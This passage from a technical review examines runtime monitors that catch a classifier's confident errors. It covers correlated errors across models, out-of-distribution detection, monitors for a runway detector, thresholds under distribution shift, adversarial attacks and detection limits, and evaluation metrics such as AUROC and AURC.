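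The loss predictors gained more where this error was larger. For decision trees, support vector machines and naive Bayes classifiers, they also did better on the subgroups with worse calibration. Logistic regression, random forests and neural networks were well calibrated overall. For these three, a neural loss predictor had almost no advantage in any subgroup, so a monitor with the same features would add practically nothing.

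Image classifiers leave more room for improvement, at least on harder tasks. Rabanser and Papernot trained a ResNet-18 on 80% of the training images. They used the other 20% to train a small network to predict from the classifier's internal features whether the classifier was wrong. The small network's advantage over the classifier's own confidence hardly grew during training on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, but it grew a lot on CIFAR-100 and even more on a collection of car models. Temperature scaling did not prevent this, so average overconfidence probably isn't the whole explanation.

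When Rabanser and Papernot applied the same test to an ensemble of five networks, the advantage stayed near its starting level on all three datasets. An ensemble may therefore already contain most of the information such a monitor could add. But they reported only changes since the first pass through the training data, so a flat curve does not prove that the advantage was zero. They also derived a limit on the ranking error from the advantage, but one step of their proof gives false positives the wrong sign, so the experiment is the better evidence.

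### Replies to "fix the classifier"

The people who need a monitor often have no access to the classifier's training. A hospital that buys an X-ray classifier usually cannot retrain it, and Gollakota and colleagues note that sellers often do not disclose their training data. Changing the classifier in a regulated product may also require repeating its safety approval. Adding a separate monitor avoids this, although the monitor may need its own approval.

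A correction can also sit outside the classifier, which weakens this reply. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, who introduced multicalibration in 2018, showed that anyone who finds a failure of multicalibration can use it to correct the probabilities and lower the squared loss. The hospital could add a small program that changes 0.95 to 0.99 or 0.91 depending on the scanner. A threshold on the corrected probability would then replace the monitor. Whether to use a correction or a monitor is largely an engineering choice, but either way someone has to build a component that recognises the scanner.

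A monitor may have information that the classifier's developers never had. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that knows its patients' medical histories, while the classifier learned from X-rays pooled across several hospitals. Even if the classifier is multicalibrated for very complicated patterns in the images, a simple fact from a patient's history may identify a group for which the classifier is wrong.

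A monitor can also get extra information from another sensor. Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor that checks a network's pixel-by-pixel labelling of a street scene against the geometry measured by a laser scanner. Another monitor uses a second camera to find objects that a detector has missed. If the detector finds an object in one camera's image but not in the nearly identical image from the other camera, it has probably missed the object in the second image.

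It is also easier to reject a prediction than to replace it with the right one. Each prediction for scanner B has a 9% chance of being wrong. By Chow's rule, rejecting it is worthwhile if an error does more than about 11 times as much harm as the fallback, but changing it to "pneumonia" would be right only 9% of the time. With 43 classes of road sign, even certainty that a prediction is wrong does not identify which of the other 42 classes is correct.

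A monitor may need little information about the classes to detect some images that are too poor to diagnose. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues, 2026) tested a blur score on photographs of skin lesions, using simple image filters and no information about skin disease. Dermatologists had marked 18 of the 270 images as too poor to diagnose. One threshold on the score rejected 11 of these 18 along with 26% of the good images, and a stricter one rejected 15 along with 37%. The score performed poorly, detecting little more than twice as many of the 18 as rejecting the same number of images at random would, and 18 images are very few. But the filters did detect some images that even specialists could not diagnose.

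The objection is strongest when the same developers train the classifier and the monitor on the same data. Some networks have a second output that predicts the loss, like the active learning module described earlier. For classification, Gollakota and colleagues conclude that either this output has little advantage over the main output or the main output could still be improved. The loss output may still help during training by identifying complicated groups of inputs on which the classifier is miscalibrated.

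### Two models can fail on the same inputs

A second classifier is a common choice of monitor, with the system rejecting any prediction on which the two disagree. If there are only two classes, this misses exactly the inputs on which both are wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the share of such inputs in terms of the two error rates, p₁ and p₂, and the correlation ρ between the errors:

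both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the base model is wrong on 5% of inputs and the second model on 10%:

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Base model's errors that disagreement reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 25% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5.0% | 0% |

Even a moderate correlation makes the second model far less useful than its accuracy suggests.

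The classic evidence that separate development does not make errors independent comes from ordinary software. In the 1970s, Chen and Avizienis proposed having several teams write the same program and using the majority's output. Knight and Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, working separately from a single specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 trial cases.

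Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random cases. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of those cases.

In the published counts, one program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 of the million cases, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed on 936, including all 323 that the Virginia program failed on. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same case. Comparing their outputs might still have revealed some of the shared failures, because each program produced 241 outputs for each case and the wrong ones need not have matched.

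About half of the faults affected more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that testing removes unusual mistakes more easily than common ones. Supporters of multi-version programming criticised the study, and the researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

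In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. The agents used different models and three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with an expected 115. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson had also suspected difficulty, but did not think ambiguity had caused the common faults in their own study.

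Redundancy still helped a great deal. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a majority vote among three failed 131 times, and 68% of the possible groups of three never failed. But if the failures had been independent, a vote among three would have failed less than once on average, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than 200.

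### Shared errors among AI models

Machine-learning models often learn from the same data, which gives them additional reasons to fail together. If a training collection contains no snow-covered signs, neither the classifier nor the monitor can learn from them. If annotators repeatedly make the same mistake, both models may learn it. Held-out data from the same collection does not solve either problem.

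*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Some of this agreement probably arises because one wrong option is more tempting than the others, rather than from similar training.

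More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Better models presumably no longer make the easy mistakes, and the difficult questions that remain tend to mislead all of them. Replacing the monitor with a more accurate model may therefore reduce its errors but make the remaining ones more like the classifier's.

Adding more models does not necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

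Choosing models from different families also does little to prevent shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 language models judge whether statements were true, and read the judgements from the models' text and from probes on their internal activations. For one type of probe, errors had a correlation of 0.26 in pairs from different families and 0.36 in pairs from the same family, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% when the families differed. For another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of family mattered much less than the choice of models.

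The models' errors were still correlated when probes read their internal activations. Both models accepted 13.3% of the false statements when judged by their text and 9.1% when judged by the probes. The probes did better because they were more accurate, and their errors were at least as correlated as those in the text.

Gorbett and colleagues point out that contradictions can reveal some shared errors without labels. If two models each accept both that 5 is less than 8 and that 5 is more than 8, they share at least one mistake. But if both accept only the false statement, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error. Training a model to be consistent can therefore hide its errors from this kind of monitor.

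Using models that differ more helps if they differ in the right way. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how well text from one model helps to compress text from another. Models whose texts shared less structure also shared fewer wrong answers. Majority votes by groups of five models chosen with this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than votes by random groups of similar ability. The gain is useful for a measure that needs no labels, but about 90% of the wrong answers remain.

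### Errors that no monitor with the same inputs can catch

Some shared errors occur because the input does not contain the answer. Suppose dirt makes a group of speed limit signs look identical in photographs, and 99 of every 100 read 30 while one reads 80. The base model predicts 30 with a confidence of 0.99, which is perfectly calibrated. A monitor that receives only the photograph has to treat all 100 signs alike, so it can catch the one error only by also rejecting the 99 correct predictions.

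This is the Bayes noise in the decomposition of the rejection gap, and an extreme case of the errors that CANARY cannot detect. In the X-ray example, the 50 errors from scanner A are of this kind if the images contain no clue beyond the scanner. To catch them, the monitor would have to reject every image from scanner A.

| Cause of the error | Can a monitor with the same inputs catch it? | What helps |
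|---|---|---|
| A weakness specific to the base model | Often | A second model, or training on the base model's errors |
| A gap or repeated mistake in the shared training data | Usually not, if it learns from the same data | New labelled data from other sources |
| Ambiguity in the input | Only by rejecting similar correct predictions | Another measurement |

These causes can be hard to tell apart. Cino and colleagues trained five image networks to classify skin lesions and found 823 images that all five got wrong. If each network's errors had fallen on random images, all five would have got between 0 and 3 of the same images wrong. The networks had learned from the same collection, so the shared errors could have come from the training data or from the images themselves.

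Cino and colleagues asked six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, to diagnose 190 of the difficult images and 80 images that all the networks had classified correctly. The dermatologists' diagnoses matched the recorded label 29.6% of the time on the difficult images and 66.2% on the others. The dermatologists also agreed with one another less on the difficult images.

Wrong labels are an unlikely explanation. The researchers could trace the source of the label for 254 of the difficult images, and 245 of those labels had been confirmed by examining tissue under a microscope. The tissue samples showed the diagnosis for those patients. The photographs may have lacked the necessary information, although a better model might find signs in them that neither the dermatologists nor the networks used. Even so, a second opinion based on the same photograph is a poor safeguard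 for these patients.

A developer can use the same method on a sample of confident errors by giving experts exactly the input the base model received, without the model's prediction. If the experts find the right answer, a better monitor or base model could probably catch the error. If they also fail, spending money on another sensor or a follow-up test is likely to achieve more.

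## Does the monitor still work when inputs change or are attacked?

A monitor that learned from the base model's past errors may miss new kinds of error. The base model stays the same after training, but the images it receives can change. When a monitor trained on summer images first receives snow-covered signs, it has to extrapolate from summer errors, and its output may be meaningless. Scholz and colleagues' experiments on loss-based labelling do not test this, because their test images came from the same two collections as their training images. The evidence comes from other kinds of monitor.

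### A monitor needs examples of the new conditions

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* tests a signal based on how predictions react to small image changes. The researchers made six slightly altered copies of each image, for example by rotating it two degrees or blurring it a little. They measured how often the predicted class stayed the same and how much the confidence changed. On ordinary images, these measurements added almost no information beyond the confidence itself. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9, the stability of the predicted class separated errors from correct predictions no better than chance.

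The measurements did help on noisy images, where the classifiers' mean confidence exceeded their accuracy by 38 percentage points. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. But how much the measurements helped depended on which images the error detector had trained on. The table shows how much they improved the detector's ranking of correct predictions above errors.

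| Training images | Test images | Change in ranking, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The same type of noise | Noise | +13 |
| Other damage, including other types of noise | Noise | +6.7 |
| Undamaged images | Noise | +0.9 |
| Every kind of damage except noise | Noise | +0.2 |
| Every kind of damage except blur | Blur | −4.6 |

Preparing for fog, blur and compression would have given a developer almost no protection against noise. Training on artificially degraded images, as Vardal and colleagues did, therefore protects mainly against the kinds of damage the developer anticipated. The music monitor built by Singh and colleagues was similarly weak on unfamiliar concerts.

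Some error detectors transfer better. *DRIFT* (2026) describes one that reads an internal layer of a language model and predicts whether the model's answer is factually wrong. After training on one of four collections of questions, it also worked on the other three. Training on all four gave the most stable results, but that test included no collection new to the detector. Moving from one set of factual questions to another may be a milder change than moving from clean images to noisy ones. Another option is to use signals that need no labelled errors. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* takes this approach and reports its largest gains, which are still modest, on natural changes such as drawings of familiar objects.

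### Unfamiliar inputs and misclassified inputs

Out-of-distribution detection rejects inputs that do not resemble the training data, so it needs no labelled errors. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor should instead detect out-of-model-scope inputs, meaning those the base model gets wrong, because these only partly overlap with out-of-distribution inputs.

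Suppose a sign classifier receives 1,000 images, of which 200 are unlike its training data:

| Invented example | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar images | 760 | 40 |
| Unfamiliar images | 120 | 80 |

A perfect out-of-distribution detector rejects all 200 unfamiliar images and nothing else. It catches 80 of the 120 errors but misses the other 40, which are on familiar images. It also raises 120 false alarms by rejecting unfamiliar images that the classifier got right. Better engineering cannot improve this result, because the detector already separates familiar from unfamiliar images without error.

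The boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs is also vague. Guérin and colleagues gradually brightened photographs from CIFAR-10. At one brightness level, the classifier's accuracy had dropped by about 13%, but it still classified more than 80% of the images correctly. Whether such images count as out-of-distribution is much more a matter of choice than whether a prediction is wrong, which anyone with the label can check.

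To measure how much the difference matters, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector. They paired each of three image collections with nine sets of unfamiliar images and tested two networks on each pair, for 54 cases in total. The unfamiliar images showed new classes, had ordinary damage such as blur, or contained changes designed to fool a classifier. On images of new classes, the perfect detector caught less than 93% of the errors in the median case. It caught an even smaller share on damaged and deliberately altered images, where it also rejected many correct predictions.

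A figure near 93% is probably far too optimistic for a real system, because it depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Let u be the share of inputs that belong to new classes, all of which the base model gets wrong, and suppose it also gets 5% of familiar inputs wrong. Then

share of errors caught = u / (u + 0.05 × (1 − u))

| Share of inputs from new classes | Errors caught by a perfect detector |
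|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

A camera on a familiar route may seldom meet a new class of sign, so nearly all its errors will be on familiar ones.

Developers can also choose the wrong monitor if they rely on benchmarks for out-of-distribution detection. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors on detecting unfamiliar inputs and on detecting the classifier's errors, and got different rankings. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the internal features of training images and rejects anything outside them, clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not lead in catching unfamiliar inputs. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these had unusual features that made the boxes much larger. Leaving such images out when building the boxes raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share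 of alarms that were correct stayed at about 68%.

### Three monitors for a runway detector

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tests monitors for an aircraft landing system. The base model is an object detector, which draws a box around the runway in a camera image, so the results apply only loosely to classifiers. An image counts as an error if the model misses the runway or draws a box that does not match it closely, so some of the errors are missed runways rather than confident wrong answers.

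The first monitor checks operating conditions, using the aircraft's position and angles (which would come from other sensors) to reject images taken outside the approach path the system was designed for. The second looks for unfamiliar images. It measures brightness, saturation, edges and the variety of pixel values, and rejects an image if any of the four is extreme compared with the training images. The third looks for errors using boxes around the internal features of correct detections, much like Outside-the-Box. Unlike a loss-based monitor, none of the three learned from labelled errors.

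Dario and colleagues report three quantities, each as a share of all images: safety gain (errors the monitor catches), residual hazard (errors it accepts, which is the same as the remaining error rate), and availability cost (false alarms). The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways absent from the training data. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published figures.

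| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 20.5% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar images | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.1% | 19.9% |
| Errors | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 10.6% | 18.1% |
| Conditions and unfamiliar images | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 34.9% | 19.5% |
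| Conditions and errors | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27.7% | 17.6% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 40.8% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors for operating conditions and unfamiliar images cut the hazard from 0.202 to 0.127, at an availability cost of 0.275. But they reject 34.9% of the images, and rejecting the same share at random would have cut the hazard to about 0.132. Almost all of the reduction comes from using the detector less often, which is why selective risk barely changes.

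The error-focused monitor did better, rejecting 10.6% of the images and catching about 20% of the errors, nearly twice as many as rejecting the same number of images at random would catch. Pairing it with the operating-conditions monitor gave the same hazard, 0.127, with a cost of only 0.203.

Dario and colleagues take the nearly additive gains as evidence that the monitors complement each other, but this evidence is weak because three random filters would also have nearly additive gains. The researchers do conclude that the system rejects too many good images for safety-critical use. Besides finding errors, the operating-conditions monitor stops the system from running in conditions where nobody has specified how it should behave.

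### The error-focused monitor on damaged images

Dario and colleagues then damaged the test images with five effects, each at three strengths, which reversed the ranking of the two image-based monitors. The percentages below are calculated from their results.

| Test images | Error rate without a monitor | Unfamiliarity monitor: images rejected | Unfamiliarity monitor: errors caught | Error-focused monitor: images rejected | Error-focused monitor: errors caught |
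|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 20% | 19% | 20% | 11% | 20% |
| Strong fog | 29% | 95% | 96% | 17% | 27% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 19% | 16% | 17% | 16% |
| Strong brightening | 61% | 100% | 100% | 30% | 34% |
| Strong defocus blur | 62% | 100% | 100% | 28% | 21% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 13% | 6% |

With strong noise, the error-focused monitor caught only 6% of the errors, while rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught about 13%. Dario and colleagues explain that such a monitor depends on the base model's features, which the noise also distorts. Another possible reason is that the monitor checks the features of runways the model has detected, so if noise makes the model miss the runway altogether, the monitor may have nothing to check.

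The unfamiliarity monitor caught every error under strong noise because it rejected every image. That is sensible when 82% of the model's outputs are wrong, but harder to defend in strong fog, where the model was right on 71% of images and the monitor still rejected 95% of them. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because images this degraded are rare in practice. How rare they are depends on the airport, and a system that shuts down in fog needs a fallback that works in fog. Medium frosted blur is the worst case in the table, because the error rate nearly doubled and neither monitor reacted much.

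The researchers recommend running the unfamiliarity monitor first, then running the error-focused monitor on the images it accepts. The results support this order when images are obviously damaged. When the damage is subtler, the second monitor would still have to work on images that the first wrongly accepts.

### Scoring both kinds of failure together

A system that uses two monitors in this way has two thresholds, and testing each monitor separately does not show how well they work together. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) score the two monitors jointly in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*. Their system accepts a prediction only if the input looks familiar enough and the confidence is high enough. The test data mix familiar images with images of new classes, and every accepted image of a new class counts as an error.

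One of their measures is the F1 score, which combines two shares:

P = accepted correct predictions / all accepted predictions

R = accepted correct predictions / all familiar inputs

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a system receives 1,000 familiar images and 200 images of new classes. It accepts 850 correct predictions, 20 wrong ones and 30 images of new classes. Then P is 850/900, or 94.4%, R is 850/1,000, or 85%, and F1 is 89.5%. The joint score is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds can reach on the test data.

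By this measure, two thresholds can never do worse than one, because a developer could always set one of them to accept everything. The table shows how much the second threshold adds by comparing confidence alone with confidence plus a familiarity score. For each column, it uses the best of the 18 or so scores that Li and colleagues tried. The average selective risk covers all coverage levels.

| Classifier and new classes | F1, confidence alone | F1, best pair | Average selective risk, confidence alone | Average selective risk, best pair |
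|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, similar classes | 67.4 | 67.7 | 20.3% | 19.6% |
| CIFAR-100, very different images | 57.0 | 59.2 | 36.8% | 31.3% |
| ImageNet, similar classes | 70.6 | 70.7 | 24.1% | 22.6% |
| ImageNet, very different images | 79.1 | 79.6 | 9.8% | 7.7% |

A familiarity score helps a photograph classifier recognise that a handwritten digit does not belong. It helps much less with a new kind of animal that resembles a known one, where a confident error is also easiest to overlook. Training the base model better improved results more than adding the second threshold did. With Li and colleagues' training recipe, which relies heavily on mixing and distorting the training images, confidence alone reached an F1 of 70.7 and 61.4 on the two CIFAR-100 tests.

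### Thresholds do not carry over

Even if a score still ranks predictions well under new conditions, the old threshold may be in the wrong place. In *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks*, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) measured how often a commercial model was wrong when its confidence was at least 0.9. The model answers multiple-choice questions and reports a probability for each option.

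| Questions | Error rate at a confidence of 0.9 or more | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DNA and protein sequences | 0% | 0–5% |
| Biosecurity | 3.9% | 3–5% |
| Biosecurity, reworded | 6.3% | 4–9% |
| Cybersecurity | 7.5% | 6–10% |
| Biology literature | 38.1% | 21–59% |

The literature figure is based on only 21 confident answers, but even the lower end of its interval is far above the rate for biosecurity. The difference between biosecurity and cybersecurity is also larger than chance would explain.

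By Chow's rule, these differences can make a threshold that works for one type of question harmful for another. Suppose an error does 20 times as much harm as a fallback. Accepting a confident biosecurity answer then does 0.039 × 20 = 0.78 times the expected harm of a fallback, so accepting it is better. The ratio is 1.5 for a confident cybersecurity answer and 7.6 for a confident literature answer, so rejecting those is better. Pooling the data would hide these differences. The calibration error was 3.4% over all 6,020 questions but reached 19.3% on one of the smaller sets. This is another failure of multicalibration, with the type of question as the group.

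Using two thresholds does not solve the problem. Li and colleagues chose thresholds for a CIFAR-100 classifier using photographs of other objects as the unfamiliar inputs, then replaced those photographs with handwritten digits.

| Rule | F1 with the old thresholds | F1 with the best thresholds for the new mix |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| Familiarity only | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

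Using both scores still worked best after the move, but its performance also dropped the most. The confidence threshold in the best pair fell from 0.927 to 0.371.

A good ranking can hide this kind of failure. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) tested detectors that classify text as human-written or machine-generated. On subject areas absent from its training data, one detector still ranked texts well, but at a usable threshold it confidently labelled most of the human-written text as machine-generated. This can happen when the scores of all texts rise together, because their order stays the same while most human-written texts move above the threshold.

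Statistical guarantees may also fail to hold when inputs change. *ShiftGuard* chooses thresholds with a certified upper limit on selective risk, but the certificate assumes that future inputs come from the same population as the images used to set the threshold. Developers can still estimate how far accuracy has dropped without labelling new data. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, the share of images above a suitably chosen confidence threshold predicted accuracy on damaged images with an average error of about 5 percentage points. This estimate does not identify which predictions are affected.

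### Deliberate attacks

An attacker can alter an input so that a classifier gets it wrong with high confidence. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples, and the changes can be too small for a person to notice. A confidence threshold can do worse than chance at telling them from ordinary inputs. In the perturbation study, 14 image classifiers were usually more confident on attacked images than on ordinary ones. An ordinary image received higher confidence than an attacked one 37% of the time at the mildest of three attack strengths, and 2% of the time at the strongest.

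A monitor can do much better if the attacker doesn't try to evade it. The consistency score distinguished ordinary from attacked images 73% to 83% of the time, depending on the strength of the attack. The researchers reached 89% to 94% by slightly altering each image and measuring how far the classifier's internal features moved.

An attacker who knows about the monitor can target both models, looking for an input that the base model gets wrong and the monitor accepts. In tests on four of the classifiers, attacks that prioritised evading the monitor made attacked images look more stable than ordinary ones. But only 6% to 9% of these attacks changed the prediction, compared with 98% to 100% of attacks that ignored the monitor. An attack that better balanced evading the monitor with changing the prediction was a greater threat. It changed 70% to 86% of predictions, and the monitor's score identified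 an attacked image only 67% of the time.

The monitor was still somewhat useful even then. Among the attacked images alone, the consistency score ranked correct predictions above wrong ones 79% to 87% of the time in all these tests. The researchers did not try stronger attacks and do not claim that the classifiers are secure. An attacker might instead try to provoke false alarms so that the system keeps using its fallback.

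### Detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a limit on how much easier it can be to notice that an input is suspicious than to classify it correctly. In his terms, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input, so the base model and its monitor together form one detector. A detector is robust up to a distance ε if it classifies the original input correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within ε.

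Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust up to half the distance, ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the input. If it accepts, use its class.
2. If it rejects, search for another input within ε/2 that the detector accepts, and use the class of that one.

Suppose an attacker has moved an input by at most ε/2. The original then lies within the search range, and the detector accepts it, so the search always finds something. Whatever it finds is at most ε/2 from the altered input and therefore at most ε from the original. A robust detector never accepts a wrong class within that distance, so the answer is correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct about half as many.

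The theorem can be used to check published claims quickly. One detector for CIFAR-10 was claimed to withstand attacks up to a distance of 2.9 on 75% of images. If so, a classifier could withstand attacks up to 1.45 on 75% of images, but the best classifier known at the time managed 30%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Most of their developers had tested only attacks that weren't tailored to the detector, and other researchers later broke many of the detectors.

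Letting a system reject inputs can double the size of the change it withstands. Results with mathematical guarantees closely match this. One classifier provably resisted changes of up to 4/255 of the brightness range on 39% of images, while a detector provably resisted changes of up to 8/255 on 37%.

The proof counts every rejection of an ordinary input as a failure, since a monitor that rejects everything would otherwise be perfectly robust. A monitor can therefore still gain security by raising more false alarms. The proof also requires a distance measure in which two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. The usual measure for a sticker on a road sign, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, lacks this property, so the theorem does not apply to such attacks.

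The search in the second step would also take far too long for any real network, so the theorem shows only that a robust detector implies a robust classifier in principle. Tramèr argues that even such a slow classifier would be a breakthrough, because robust classifiers seem to be limited by data rather than computing power, and the construction needs no extra data. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether unlimited computation would help. If it would, robust detection could be easier in practice than the theorem suggests.

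## How should a monitor be tested and its threshold set?

A monitor behind a confidence threshold checks only the predictions that pass the threshold, but most published results summarise performance over all predictions and all possible thresholds. Such a summary can look excellent even if the monitor catches no confident errors.

### What the common measures count

The common measures are based on a ranking of the test predictions from most to least trusted. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen error ranks below a randomly chosen correct prediction. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on how many errors the base model makes.

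Two other measures do. With N predictions, they are

AURC = average over all k of (errors among the k most trusted) / k

AUGRC = average over all k of (errors among the k most trusted) / N

AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is therefore the average selective risk over all coverage levels. It remains a standard measure, and *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports it together with AUROC. AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, is the average remaining error rate. Traub and colleagues proposed it in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* and showed that it depends only on AUROC and the base model's accuracy a:

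AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)²

This is the probability that, of two predictions drawn at random, either both are wrong or one is wrong and ranks above the correct one.

Excess AURC is a monitor's AURC minus that of a perfect rejection rule. Rabanser and Papernot point out that this equals the gap between the two rules, averaged over coverage. Researchers introduced it to remove the effect of the base model's accuracy, but some of that effect remains. A random ranking has an excess AURC of about 9.5% if the base model is 90% accurate, but only 1.0% if it is 99% accurate. A useless monitor on an accurate classifier can therefore score better than a useful monitor on a less accurate one.

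### A high score with no confident errors caught

Suppose a base model makes 200 predictions. It gets 180 right, all with a confidence of at least 0.9. Of its 20 errors, 18 are hesitant and 2 are confident. Three monitors rank these predictions as follows:

| Monitor | Order, from most to least trusted | AUROC | AURC | Excess AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 confident errors, 180 correct, 18 hesitant errors | 0.90 | 5.8% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
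| B | 160 correct, 18 hesitant errors, 20 correct, 2 confident errors | 0.90 | 1.6% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| C | 90 correct, 2 confident errors, 90 correct, 18 hesitant errors | 0.95 | 1.2% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

Monitor C has the best score on every measure, but its high scores come entirely from errors that a confidence threshold of 0.9 would catch anyway. If the system applies that threshold first, it rejects all 18 hesitant errors, and the monitor only has to find the 2 confident ones among the remaining 182 predictions. If the system can tolerate 9 false alarms, which is 5% of the remaining correct predictions, monitor B catches both confident errors, while A and C catch neither. C would have to reject 90 correct predictions before it reached the first error, so it does no better than chance.

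A and B have the same AUROC and AUGRC, although A ranks the confident errors as the most trustworthy predictions and B ranks them as the least. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, warn that equal AUROC values can hide such differences. AURC separates A from B because an error at the top of the ranking raises the selective risk at every coverage level. In a ranking of 200 predictions, an error in first place has about eight times the weight of an error in the middle under AURC, but only twice the weight under AUGRC.

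Researchers disagree about whether AURC's heavy weighting of confident errors is a flaw. Traub and colleagues describe two scores on CIFAR-10, one of which had the more accurate classifier and the better AUROC but the worse AURC, because of a few confident errors out of 446 on ambiguous or wrongly labelled images. Herzog and colleagues prefer excess AURC because it emphasises errors that a system keeps accepting as it becomes stricter. On their malware data, the two measures ranked methods similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91. For a monitor of confident errors, this emphasis is appropriate once people have rechecked the labels of the top-ranked errors, although monitor C shows that a good AURC is not enough.

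A metric averaged over all thresholds can also favour a monitor that does worse at the threshold the system uses. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) notes that a rule that does best at 50% to 70% coverage can have the better area under the curve but miss more critical cases at 80%. For industrial inspection, *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) therefore calls for a fixed threshold, a stated false-positive rate and the share of defects caught. AUROC does not determine any of these.

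### A direct test

A direct test for confident errors has five steps:

1. Collect labelled inputs that neither the base model nor the monitor has trained on.
2. Keep only the predictions that pass the system's confidence threshold.
3. On one part of these, set the monitor's cut-off so that it rejects a chosen share of the correct predictions, such as 5%.
4. On the rest, measure confident-error recall and the actual false-alarm rate.
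5. On the same predictions, measure the recall of random rejection and of a stricter confidence threshold, both at the monitor's false-alarm rate.

A stricter confidence threshold is usually a stronger baseline than random rejection, and it takes no work to build. If raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.97 rejects 5% of the correct predictions and catches 30% of the confident errors, a monitor that also rejects 5% of the correct predictions but catches only 25% of the confident errors is not worth using on its own.

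*ShiftGuard* shows why the test has to focus on confident predictions. It tested whether adding a feature distance to confidence and entropy improves error detection on CIFAR-10. The table gives the number of errors among the most trusted of 10,000 test predictions.

| Predictions accepted | Errors, entropy alone | Errors, confidence, entropy and distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8 | 34 |
| 7,000 | 43 | 111 |
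| 8,000 | 98 | 171 |
| 9,000 | 281 | 286 |

The two scores look equally good at 90% coverage, but among the 5,000 most trusted predictions, the combined score lets through more than four times as many errors as the other.

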